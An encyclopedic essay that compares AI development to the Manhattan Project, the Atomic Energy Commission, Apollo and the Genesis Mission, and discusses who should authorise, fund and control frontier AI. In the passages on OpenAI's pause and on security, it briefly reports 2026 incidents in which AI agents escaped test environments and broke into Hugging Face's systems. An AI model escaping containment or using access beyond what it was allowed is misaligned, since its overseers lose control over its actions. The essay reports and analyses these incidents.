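# Developing transformative AI as a long-term public project under democratic control

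## What it means to develop AI as a public project

Developing artificial intelligence (AI) as a public project means that authorities answerable to voters build the most powerful AI systems themselves or decide whether anyone may build them. Supporters usually point to earlier technologies that states developed, such as the atomic bomb, the spacecraft that reached the Moon, and the particle accelerators of CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. For the bomb and the Moon landings, the United States government set the goal and paid for the work. Private firms did much of the work as contractors, but none of them could have decided to build or sell a bomb.

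In AI, by contrast, the frontier developers (the organisations that train the most capable models of their time) are mostly companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They choose their own aims and keep the models they train. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call this arrangement "Light-Touch" because government regulates the companies only lightly. They doubt that it can last, since they expect governments to step in as AI gains military and economic weight. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the public has learned about the technology and its risks primarily from the developers, and the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves on safety.

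Writers on the subject use several names for the AI they have in mind:

- Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Authors set the bar at different heights, and their forecasts differ partly for that reason.
- Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field.

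### Money, ownership and authority

Public stewardship means that bodies answerable to voters control how a technology is developed, through ownership, funding or binding direction. Under private stewardship, companies and their owners have that control, subject to the law. "Public" can refer to funding, ownership or authority, and a project may be public in one of these senses but not the others.

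Public money means that taxpayers bear the cost. In the United States it normally comes as an appropriation, a legislature's vote of money for a stated purpose, usually for one year. This gives the legislature a crude form of control, because it can refuse to renew the funding. Paying does not by itself make the state an owner. American universities, for example, can generally keep the patents on inventions that federal grants paid for.

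Public ownership means that the state owns the company, the equipment or the results. The most complete form is nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership or control of a company. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund held on behalf of citizens, may instead buy a small block of shares. The citizens then receive part of the profit, but the fund has no more say over which models the company trains than any other shareholder with the same stake.

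Public authority is the power to direct the work or to stop it. A government can have this power without funding or owning the work. A nuclear regulator, for example, can order a private reactor to shut down. A legislature or an agency usually exercises this authority, but some reformers would give part of it to a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot to study a question and make a recommendation or decision. Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. This is a question about authority, and a state could fund or own the whole industry without answering it.

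A company can call for public control of AI while keeping important decisions for itself, as OpenAI does in *Research acceleration* (2026). It writes that AGI "must be democratically governed", and that whether to let AI improve itself rapidly must depend partly on informed democratic choices. It also promises to slow or stop work whenever the safety risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI itself decides when that is the case. In the summer of 2026, after its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it put tighter security restrictions on Astra, its most capable model at the time. Over the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the training work OpenAI analysed, and other models took up about 85 percent of the computing power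 this freed. An authority that could halt only a named model would therefore have had little effect on the total amount of training.

A public project also need not be centralised. A centralised project is a single effort that absorbs or excludes rivals building the same technology. A government could instead pay for many laboratories and let them compete. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* sorts its scenarios by whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI, and a dominant actor could be a company as easily as a state.

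### How the argument from past projects works

Much of the case for public development relies on analogies, which list the features that AI supposedly shares with a past project and draw a conclusion about what governments should do. *Charting a New Course* (Leader, 2023) is an unusually full example. Alex Leader, a strategy consultant, wrote it shortly after a boardroom struggle at OpenAI. He took the struggle as proof that private firms are unfit to build a technology that he compares to the atomic bomb.

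Leader uses three past projects as models. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is his model for concentrating select experts in dedicated facilities under one chain of command when democracies must stay ahead of an authoritarian state or an unregulated company. The Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon, is his model for setting a goal that the public can understand and support, and he suggests disease, climate change or inequality as the equivalent for AI. He values ARPANET, the computer network funded by the United States Defense Department from which the internet grew, for its open standards and the many institutions that contributed to it. He concludes that democratic governments should develop AGI themselves rather than only regulate the firms that do, as others propose.

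The argument can fail at any step. AI may lack the relevant feature. Apollo, for example, had a goal that anyone could check, which was to land a crew on the Moon and bring them home safely, whereas researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. The feature may also have come with another that the proponent does not want. Leader wants the Manhattan Project's command structure without its secrecy, along with ARPANET's openness. He calls this combination a balance, but he does not say which decisions the central command would make and which it would leave to the network, a division that people in a real agency would dispute.

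The choice of a precedent doesn't settle the conclusion either. Barnett and Scher also consider a state-led effort, the "US National Project", in which the United States government races to develop advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. They grant that such a project could apply safeguards centrally and keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and they rate the risk of misuse as low. They rate three other risks as high: people losing control of the AI, great powers going to war over it, and an authoritarian regime entrenching itself. Leader admires the speed of a government in a hurry, while Barnett and Scher see the hurry as the danger. The records of past projects can narrow this disagreement a little, because they contain evidence on whether the people nominally in charge could steer the work once it was under way.

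### Four questions for every case

A comparison between AI and any past project needs the same facts each time:

- **Who authorised it, and who could stop it?** The answer should name a body and a means, such as a vote, an order or a refusal to renew funds. The power to start a project and the power to stop it may lie with different people.
- **Who paid, and for how long?** A project that needs a new appropriation every year has to win its argument every year. One with a dedicated tax or a treaty behind it does not.
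- **Who owned the results?** For older projects these were machines, patents and data. For AI they include the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are enough, with suitable computers, to run the model.
- **What kept it going when governments changed?** Sometimes the cause was a commitment device, a rule, fund or office that makes it costly for later governments to abandon a course. Jobs in many electoral districts, or fear of a rival state, can have the same effect without anyone having designed them for it.

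Leader proposes a National AGI Development Agency, an AGI Development Act to set ethical and safety standards, and a coalition of democratic countries to agree on common standards. The act would presumably also authorise the project. He suggests funding it with a special tax on technology companies that profit from data, which would bring in steady revenue and be harder to cut in a bad year than an ordinary appropriation. He names no body with the power to halt the agency's work, and he wants wide access to AGI but does not say who would own it. His only comment on changes of government is that the plan needs political will, though a later legislature could repeal both the tax and the act.

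### The problem of time

A project across generations takes thirty years or more, so it has to continue through changes of government. In the United States, thirty years covers seven or eight presidential terms and about thirty annual appropriations. Many of the people who pay at the beginning will not live to see the end. Democratic decisions also tend to favour people living now over people who will live later, a tendency called presentism, which puts such projects at a disadvantage from the start. The two precedents that writers on AI cite most were much shorter. The Manhattan Project took about three years to produce a bomb, and Apollo reached the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal.

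Some forecasters think that AI will leave even less time than that, because if AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each generation of systems will help to build the next one sooner. OpenAI says that in September 2026 it reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would be able to set its own research questions. The date is the company's own target, and over half of the present systems' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

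The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, has changed its forecast dates several times in one year. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, changed little. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. A company with such an AI would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI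 able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The largest single cause of the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Lifland and colleagues' summary, Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this they calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a figure below 4 percent.

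That strongly suggests something had changed, but it gives little basis for a precise date. METR studied only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. A model that was just so wrong may be wrong again, in either direction, and the forecasters warn that their hurried analysis may contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

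The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey run from 20 April to 11 May, gives much later dates. It sets a high bar for AGI, defining it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, gave 2047. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives this century, the experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent.

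Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions. A laboratory could replace its own researchers with AI years before anyone sold a system that beat good lawyers, accountants and architects at an affordable price. The panel also answered half a year before METR's assessment appeared. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) provides another reason to give the panel's later dates less weight. It compared earlier forecasts with eighteen months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. However, accuracy over eighteen months does not show who will be right about the next ten years.

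Even on the later dates, a thirty-year project that a legislature founded in 2026 would finish in 2056, after the panel's median date for AGI. On the November forecasts, the decisive step would come before the next American presidential term begins in January 2029. A sensible plan has to allow for both the earlier and the later dates. Similarly, thezvi says that any plan for AI should not depend on having time beyond 2027, and should still hold up if events take longer.

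One reason a long horizon can still matter is that governments may slow development on purpose. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are explicitly conditional on progress as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't estimate what happens if states intervene. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the group offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Barnett and Scher favour an international halt until researchers can justify confidence in safety, and think this could take decades of work. A delay that long would itself be a public project across generations. Each new government would have to renew the restriction without a visible achievement, such as a rocket or laboratory, to show for it, because the benefit, if it worked, would be that harm was prevented.

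The other is that a powerful system may need public control for generations, however quickly its makers built it. Nuclear weapons are a precedent. They took three years to make, and governments have had to guard them for eight decades. Here the forecasts mainly affect when the institutions must be ready. A legislature can create a long-lived institution to guard the system at any time, but if the November forecasters are right, it has about a year to do so before the system exists.

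## The Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Army secretly ran the wartime project that built the atomic bomb, with the President's approval and almost no involvement from Congress. A year after Hiroshima, Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the bombs, factories and laboratories and managed them for 28 years. People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" usually mean only the wartime years. The Commission is at least as relevant, because its record is evidence of how well elected officials could control a dangerous technology once it existed.

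### The secret wartime project

The Manhattan Project grew out of private lobbying. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt that uranium might make a new type of bomb possible and that Germany might already be building one. Roosevelt set up a small committee, which achieved little. In 1941 British calculations persuaded American scientists that a bomb was feasible. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research, then got Roosevelt's approval for a much larger effort. The Army Corps of Engineers took over in the summer of 1942 and named its new command the Manhattan Engineer District.

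Congress never voted on whether to build an atomic bomb. Alex Wellerstein's *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how officials avoided a vote. Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that defending a budget request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the work, so Roosevelt paid for the early stages from discretionary funds. Officials turned away members of Congress who tried to audit the project, including Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into war spending. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked Truman in 1943 to leave the project alone, and he agreed. Truman did not get a full briefing until 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after Roosevelt died and he became President.

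By 1944 the project needed more money than Roosevelt could provide without Congress. In February Stimson and Bush told three leaders of the House about the bomb, and a few senators learned of it in June. These leaders got the money approved under vague headings in the military budget and kept their colleagues from asking about it.

Bush had guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, but the final bill was about $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 dollars (Martin and Halina, *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*). At its peak the project employed nearly one in a thousand Americans, most of whom did not know what they were helping to make. About 80 percent of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium. Only 4 percent went to Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors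 for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and gave up any claim to patents.

Roosevelt had won his elections, and Congress had declared war and voted the military budgets, so the project had some democratic authority. But voters and nearly all lawmakers did not know about it, so they could not stop it. According to the Federation of American Scientists essay, fewer than a dozen people handled wartime policy on the bomb, and its purpose changed without much debate. The scientists had started the work because they feared a German bomb and wanted to deter its use. By 1945 officials assumed that they would use the first bombs themselves, and the target had moved from Germany to Japan. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which argued against a surprise attack and predicted an arms race. Decision-makers did not take it seriously.

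### The fight over civilian control, 1945–46

By the end of the war, the War Department had drafted a bill to govern atomic energy in peacetime. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October 1945. The May-Johnson bill would have created a commission of nine part-time members, with a full-time administrator to run daily operations. Serving military officers could have held the top posts. The President could have removed commissioners only for limited reasons, and anyone who broke the security rules would have risked a heavy fine and a long prison sentence. May's committee planned only one day of hearings on the bill.

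Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos objected that the bill would leave the Army in control and keep their research under military secrecy. They went to Washington, explained the physics to lawmakers and journalists, and founded the group that became the Federation of American Scientists. May had to reopen his hearings, and Truman withdrew his support for the bill. The Senate gave the subject to a new special committee chaired by Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut. On 20 December McMahon introduced a rival bill that provided for five full-time civilian commissioners whom the President could dismiss.

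Congress passed McMahon's bill with changes the military wanted. In February 1946 newspapers reported that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained information about the bomb, and senators responded by tightening the secrecy rules. They also added a committee of officers who could follow the Commission's military work and raise objections with their own departments, which could take them to the President. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

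These ten months were the most democratic part of the story. Lawmakers chose between two published bills after open hearings, and citizens who had never held office changed the outcome. This was possible because Hiroshima had revealed that the bomb existed. *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, Minval Politika's Russian version of a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, argues that AI has not yet had a comparable moment. Models have left their test environments and reached the internet without permission, but these incidents have not yet caused large-scale damage, and most people have not experienced them. The essay therefore argues that they probably cannot sustain the political pressure that lasting oversight would need. Waiting for a disaster to create that pressure would be a poor plan, because lawmakers would again be writing the law after the harm.

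### The state monopoly and how it ended

Under the 1946 Act, the government owned all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and almost every plant that could produce it. Inventors could not patent nuclear weapons. Information about weapons and nuclear fuel was secret from the moment it was created, even if a private scientist had worked it out alone. Companies still ran many of the plants, but as contractors.

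Congress oversaw the Commission through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives. The Commission had a legal duty to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could send bills to both chambers. Lawmakers therefore had far more power over the bomb than during the war, but only the eighteen committee members held it. They did much of their work in closed session, and many became advocates of the programme they were supposed to oversee.

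The decision to develop the hydrogen bomb is a good test of the arrangement. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the Commission's scientific advisers, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme, as did three of the five commissioners. McMahon, by then chairman of the joint committee, urged Truman to go ahead, and Truman gave the order on 31 January 1950. Elected officials were entitled to overrule their experts, but the public knew of the dispute mainly through leaks, and most members of Congress had no part in it.

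The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under licence from the Commission, although the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. The Commission now had to both promote nuclear power and ensure its safety. By the early 1970s critics thought it was neglecting safety and the environment in favour of promotion, and in 1971 a federal court ruled that its environmental reviews of new plants fell short of the law. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. The following January a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and another agency took over research and weapons work. That agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, when Congress also abolished the joint committee.

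After 1954, citizens had more power over privately owned reactors than they had ever had over the government's. A company that wanted a licence had to apply in public, opponents could take part in the hearings, and judges could overrule the Commission. People outside the government had no such means of challenging a weapons plant. The law could therefore provide for public control without state ownership, which gave the public little control while secrecy lasted.

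### Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to popularise the comparison in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that the United States government would take charge of AGI development between 2026 and 2028, move a few hundred leading researchers to a secure site, and have a trillion-dollar computing cluster built in the country. He presented this mainly as a prediction, reasoning that no government would leave a technology of such military importance to a start-up. As of late November 2026, private companies still lead the work, though his forecast runs to the end of 2028.

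In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Its main practical suggestion was to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The project would have had public money and a public goal, but private companies would have owned it. The original Manhattan Project had no competing private bomb-makers to pay, and its contractors worked on terms that today's AI companies would be unlikely to accept.

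The Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, has compared AI development to the project. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. His department also posted on X that AI "is the next Manhattan Project". Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* cites the post as typical of the administration's nuclear metaphors.

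### The Genesis Mission

President Trump made the comparison official on 24 November 2025, when he signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order's practical instructions are more modest. The Secretary of Energy must connect the government's supercomputers, scientific datasets and laboratories in one secure platform. Researchers are to use it to train AI models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of experiments. The goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

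The order is about using AI in science, from fusion energy to semiconductors. It does not set AGI as a goal, and it gives the government no power over what OpenAI or Anthropic may train. The Department of Energy has since begun to call the tools "Super Intelligence". Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the term for software for designing enzymes, simulating a fusion device and running particle accelerators. These tools may be valuable, but none is superintelligence in the usual sense.

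The order's legal basis is weak. An executive order binds federal agencies but cannot provide new funding, and this one applies only as far as Congress appropriates money. A later president could revoke it without Congress. On 2 December, eight days after Trump signed the order, Representative Kennedy of Utah introduced a bill (Congress, 2025) that would give it the force of law, so that only another act of Congress could undo it. The order requires the Secretary of Energy to report once a year to the President, through the White House science adviser and the budget director. It does not require a similar report to Congress, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the joint committee informed at all times.

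Reports about the mission's size give several very different sums. The table uses figures from the department's October announcement, FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, and UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, which relies on reporting by *Science News*.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than $5 billion | Commitments from around 15 federal agencies | FedScoop |
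| $2.5 billion | Contributions from industry, such as computing power and access to models | FedScoop |
| $434 million | The Department of Energy's spending in the first year | UA.News |
| $159 million | Twelve awards announced in October 2026 | Department of Energy |
| $1.2 billion | White House request for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, which both chambers rejected | FedScoop |
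| About $467.8 million | Ceiling for Genesis work in a Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 | FedScoop |

The Manhattan Project cost about $10 billion a year in 2019 dollars, if Martin and Halina's figure is spread evenly over its three years. That is more than twenty times what the Department of Energy reportedly spent on Genesis in its first year. Even the larger figure of $5 billion comes from many agencies with their own priorities. Nevertheless, members of Congress wrote in *Letter to Secretary Wright in Support of the Genesis Mission* (Office of Rep. Wittman, 2026) that the mission "goes well beyond the Manhattan Project and Apollo missions".

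At the end of November 2026, a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December still held the department at the previous year's funding level. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, calls it "a decade-long endeavor" that cannot reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own. He also faces the charge that Genesis takes money from other science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that when the government pledged the $5 billion in July, overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. Gil told Zhang that his office was not diverting research funds.

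The United States could build the bomb quickly only after decades of earlier physics research. According to The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025), the project's useful lessons are about talent and steady research funding, and China has been quicker to apply them. A government that announces a new Manhattan Project while cutting general research funding is neglecting the kind of long-term research that the original depended on.

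Ownership also differs from the wartime model. Teams that win awards typically keep their inventions, and the government receives rights to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. That may attract good applicants, but it leaves much of the commercial value in private hands.

Despite its weaknesses, Genesis is far more open than the Manhattan Project, which it invokes. Within weeks, the House science committee discussed it at a public hearing, where the chairman praised its partnerships with universities and industry (Babin 2025, *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin*). Both chambers cut the President's request through the ordinary budget process. The Democrats who will control that committee from January plan to investigate how the administration spends science money, and Representative Zoe Lofgren, its likely chair, wants laws that are "more prescriptive" about spending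 (FedScoop, *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*). Bush kept the Manhattan Project secret to avoid this kind of scrutiny, which Congress can use to shrink or end Genesis.

### One weapon and a general technology

Genesis is only one reading of the analogy. Aschenbrenner and the US-China Commission meant a project to build AGI itself, and most objections concern that version. Martin and Halina began with the state of the science. By 1942 physicists understood how a nucleus splits, and the remaining problems were hard but clear. The project had to separate a rare form of uranium from a common one, make enough plutonium, and find a way to detonate it. The first test, in July 1945, showed everyone present that the bomb worked. Researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence and no agreed test for AGI, so Martin and Halina thought a crash programme would be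 a much riskier investment.

Developers have since built far more capable systems without such a theory, which weakens the argument that money alone cannot produce progress. The argument still has force when the aim is safety. A government could buy more chips and expect a more capable model, but no one knows how much money it would take to make that model reliably controllable.

The bomb also had one use and one customer, whereas a general AI model can write software, plan an attack or help a chemist, and most of its users are civilians. Electricity may be a closer parallel. Every tank and bomber depends on it, but the American government never needed to run all the power stations, because it could buy electricity and keep its weapon designs secret. If AI is similar, the state could protect its military applications and leave the underlying models to industry. That would not be enough if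 anyone who obtained a copy of a model could use it to do serious harm. Supporters of a central project also point out that the most capable models need enormous clusters of specialised chips, which a government could perhaps control as it once controlled uranium enrichment.

In 1946 the government already owned the plants and the nuclear material, so Congress was writing an existing monopoly into law. In AI, by contrast, private companies own the computers and employ the researchers. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, thinks it is already too late for governments to monopolise the technology (*Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, 2024). To create a similar monopoly in AI, Congress would have to buy or seize the leading American companies, and it would still have no control over those abroad.

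Martin and Halina doubted in 2019 that governments would concentrate wartime sums on AI. Much of the money came from private investors instead, and in *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) gives this as the main reason the comparison with the Manhattan Project fails. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the project would not have caused a stock market crash. Roosevelt could have cancelled the bomb without most people noticing, but a government that wanted to halt a privately financed AI boom would have to accept large losses for investors, including losses to many voters' savings.

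Martin and Halina prefer the electrical grid as a model. It grew piecemeal from private companies, people disagreed about who should control it, and regulators had to step in before it could work on a large scale. The 1954 Act is the closest parallel in nuclear history. It let companies own reactors, but only with a license. Congress gave the licensing to an agency that was also responsible for making the industry grow, a mistake that an AI licensing law could easily repeat.

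### Secrecy and security

In Wellerstein's account, secrecy shaped everything about the Manhattan Project. It hid the rising cost and the change of purpose, and it kept all but a handful of people from thinking about what would happen after the war. As a result, the United States came out of the war with no coherent domestic or international policy on atomic energy. Some officials believed there was a single atomic "secret" they could keep. But secrecy had kept information from Congress more effectively than from Stalin, whose spies had reached deep into the project.

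Defenders of a government project reply that private development is worse. Aschenbrenner argued that AI companies protect their models and methods no better than an ordinary start-up would, so a determined foreign intelligence service could steal them. He thought only the state could provide enough protection. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* argues that the Army, which built the secret cities, guarded the sites and ran the counterintelligence, could do similar work again. Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, also wants to apply nuclear policy's practice of holding identifiable people accountable to AI.

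Gibbons's *War on the Rocks* essay of September 2026 gives better evidence for this side than the spy stories do. Nuclear planners use the word "surety" for keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. AI companies, by contrast, make money by spreading their product as widely and quickly as they can. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment that OpenAI had failed to secure. Gibbons concludes that surety will be much harder to achieve for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. She asks for stricter test environments, delays in releasing more capable models and strict limits on AI that improves itself.

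A regulator could require a private company to take any of these measures without the government owning the models. Government ownership would not remove the difficulty of containing a model, because guards who can stop a thief from carrying out a warhead are of little use against a program that finds a flaw in the software around it. The case for state security is strongest against foreign theft, but Soviet spies penetrated Los Alamos despite its fences and guards.

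Gibbons also compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a powerful model. The president, however, has won an election, and Congress can impeach him, the cabinet can act under the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. Company heads answer to investors. The comparison favours public authority, although Gibbons' essay in War on the Rocks also mentions doubts about how well the checks on a president work in practice. Those checks depend on other people knowing what he is doing. In 1945 Truman had the election result and the legal powers, but Congress could not have restrained him over the bomb because most of its members had never heard of it.

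Sources also disagree about how much influence scientists have. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* argues that scientists have considerable power and therefore a heavy responsibility. Martin and Halina think technical specialists often have little say over how governments use what they build. The events of 1945 support both claims. The Chicago scientists failed in June, when they could only write to officials in secret. From October, when they could talk to newspapers and senators, they helped defeat the War Department's bill. An AI project that put its researchers under wartime secrecy would remove a source of warnings that the public now has, since employees of AI companies have been resigning and speaking openly about the risks.

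### Racing and urgency

The best argument for accepting secrecy is that an emergency requires it. Wellerstein himself allows that a second Manhattan Project could be justified by a threat as grave as a Nazi atomic bomb appeared to be. Supporters of an AI project believe that China's progress is such a threat. Babin told his committee that the United States must not cede leadership in advanced technology to the Chinese Communist Party. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if he is right, even a few months' lead would matter.

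The race to build the atomic bomb before Germany was partly an illusion, because German scientists had studied the bomb but never had a serious programme to produce one. Allied intelligence had good evidence of this by the end of 1944, yet the work in the United States went faster than ever. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that the Germans had given up, and almost nobody followed him. ZNetwork's *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, an essay also published by Common Dreams, draws its main warning for AI from this history, in which scientists justified their work by the need to beat Germany and secrecy suppressed their dissent when that reason had largely gone.

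The parallel with China is imperfect because Chinese companies publish capable AI models, so their competition is documented in a way that the German bomb never was. It is still uncertain how close they are to AGI, whether their government is racing towards it, and how it would respond to an American project.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took up that last question in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a Manhattan Project for AGI rests on the false assumption that rivals would stand by while the United States acquired a lasting advantage over them. Groves could hide his factories in remote valleys, but a giant data centre is visible from space, and spies and saboteurs could target its power supply, staff and networks.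 China could steal the model, damage the training run with a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb the building.

They think that this vulnerability could keep the peace, because each state would know that a bid for dominance would invite sabotage. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It would work only if each side could tell when the other was close to a decisive system and could disable that system without starting a war. Both conditions are doubtful, because software progress can be hard to see from outside and the owner of a bombed data centre might not regard the attack as a limited measure. The objection to a racing project holds even if this kind of deterrence would fail. If a rival believes that losing the race would be intolerable, an announced crash programme gives it a reason to attack early or to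 start its own. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of great-power war as high partly for that kind of reason.

A project can avoid some of this danger if its government can offer credible limits on what it is building. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda 2026), a podcast on nuclear policy, argues that states should therefore do the harder work of governing AI at home before they pursue international frameworks. In 1945 the United States had neither domestic rules nor an international framework ready for the bomb, and its monopoly lasted only four years.

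## Apollo and the Superconducting Super Collider

Congress voted openly every year on funding for Apollo and the Superconducting Super Collider, whereas most members never knew they were funding the Manhattan Project. Apollo put twelve people on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. The Super Collider would have been the world's largest particle accelerator, but Congress cancelled it in 1993, when about a fifth of the work was done.

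Each year the President proposes a budget, and Congress votes on the appropriations. If the House and the Senate pass different bills, a conference committee of members from both negotiates a common text, which each chamber must then approve. Most federal spending, such as pensions, does not need this yearly vote because permanent laws require it. NASA's funding does need it, according to The Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration. An agency funded this way has no right to next year's money, even if it has signed contracts and dug half a tunnel.

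### How Apollo kept its money

President Kennedy asked Congress to support a Moon landing on 25 May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union had put the first person into orbit. He wanted $531 million for the first year, which also covered some smaller space projects, and an estimated $7 billion to $9 billion more over the next five years. In NASA's published text, he asks for "a firm commitment to a new course of action" and leaves the final judgment to Congress. Congress readily approved the initial funding, but it could not bind later Congresses. James Webb, who ran NASA, expected the sense of crisis to fade. According to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, he tried, with little success, to get the President and Congress to commit to funding the program until it was finished.

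Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* reconstructs the programme's cost from the budget documents NASA sent to Congress. The table shows his figures for Apollo alongside NASA's total budget.

| Fiscal year | NASA's budget ($ billion) | Share of federal spending | Apollo ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1.8 | 1.2% | 0.9 |
| 1963 | 3.7 | 2.3% | 2.0 |
| 1964 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 3.2 |
| 1965 | 5.3 | 4.3% | 3.2 |
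| 1966 | 5.2 | 4.4% | 3.3 |
| 1967 | 5.0 | 3.5% | 3.4 |
| 1968 | 4.6 | 2.7% | 3.0 |
| 1969 | 4.0 | 2.3% | 2.5 |
| 1970 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| 1971 | 3.3 | 1.6% | 1.1 |
| 1972 | 3.3 | 1.5% | 0.8 |
| 1973 | 3.4 | 1.4% | 0.2 |

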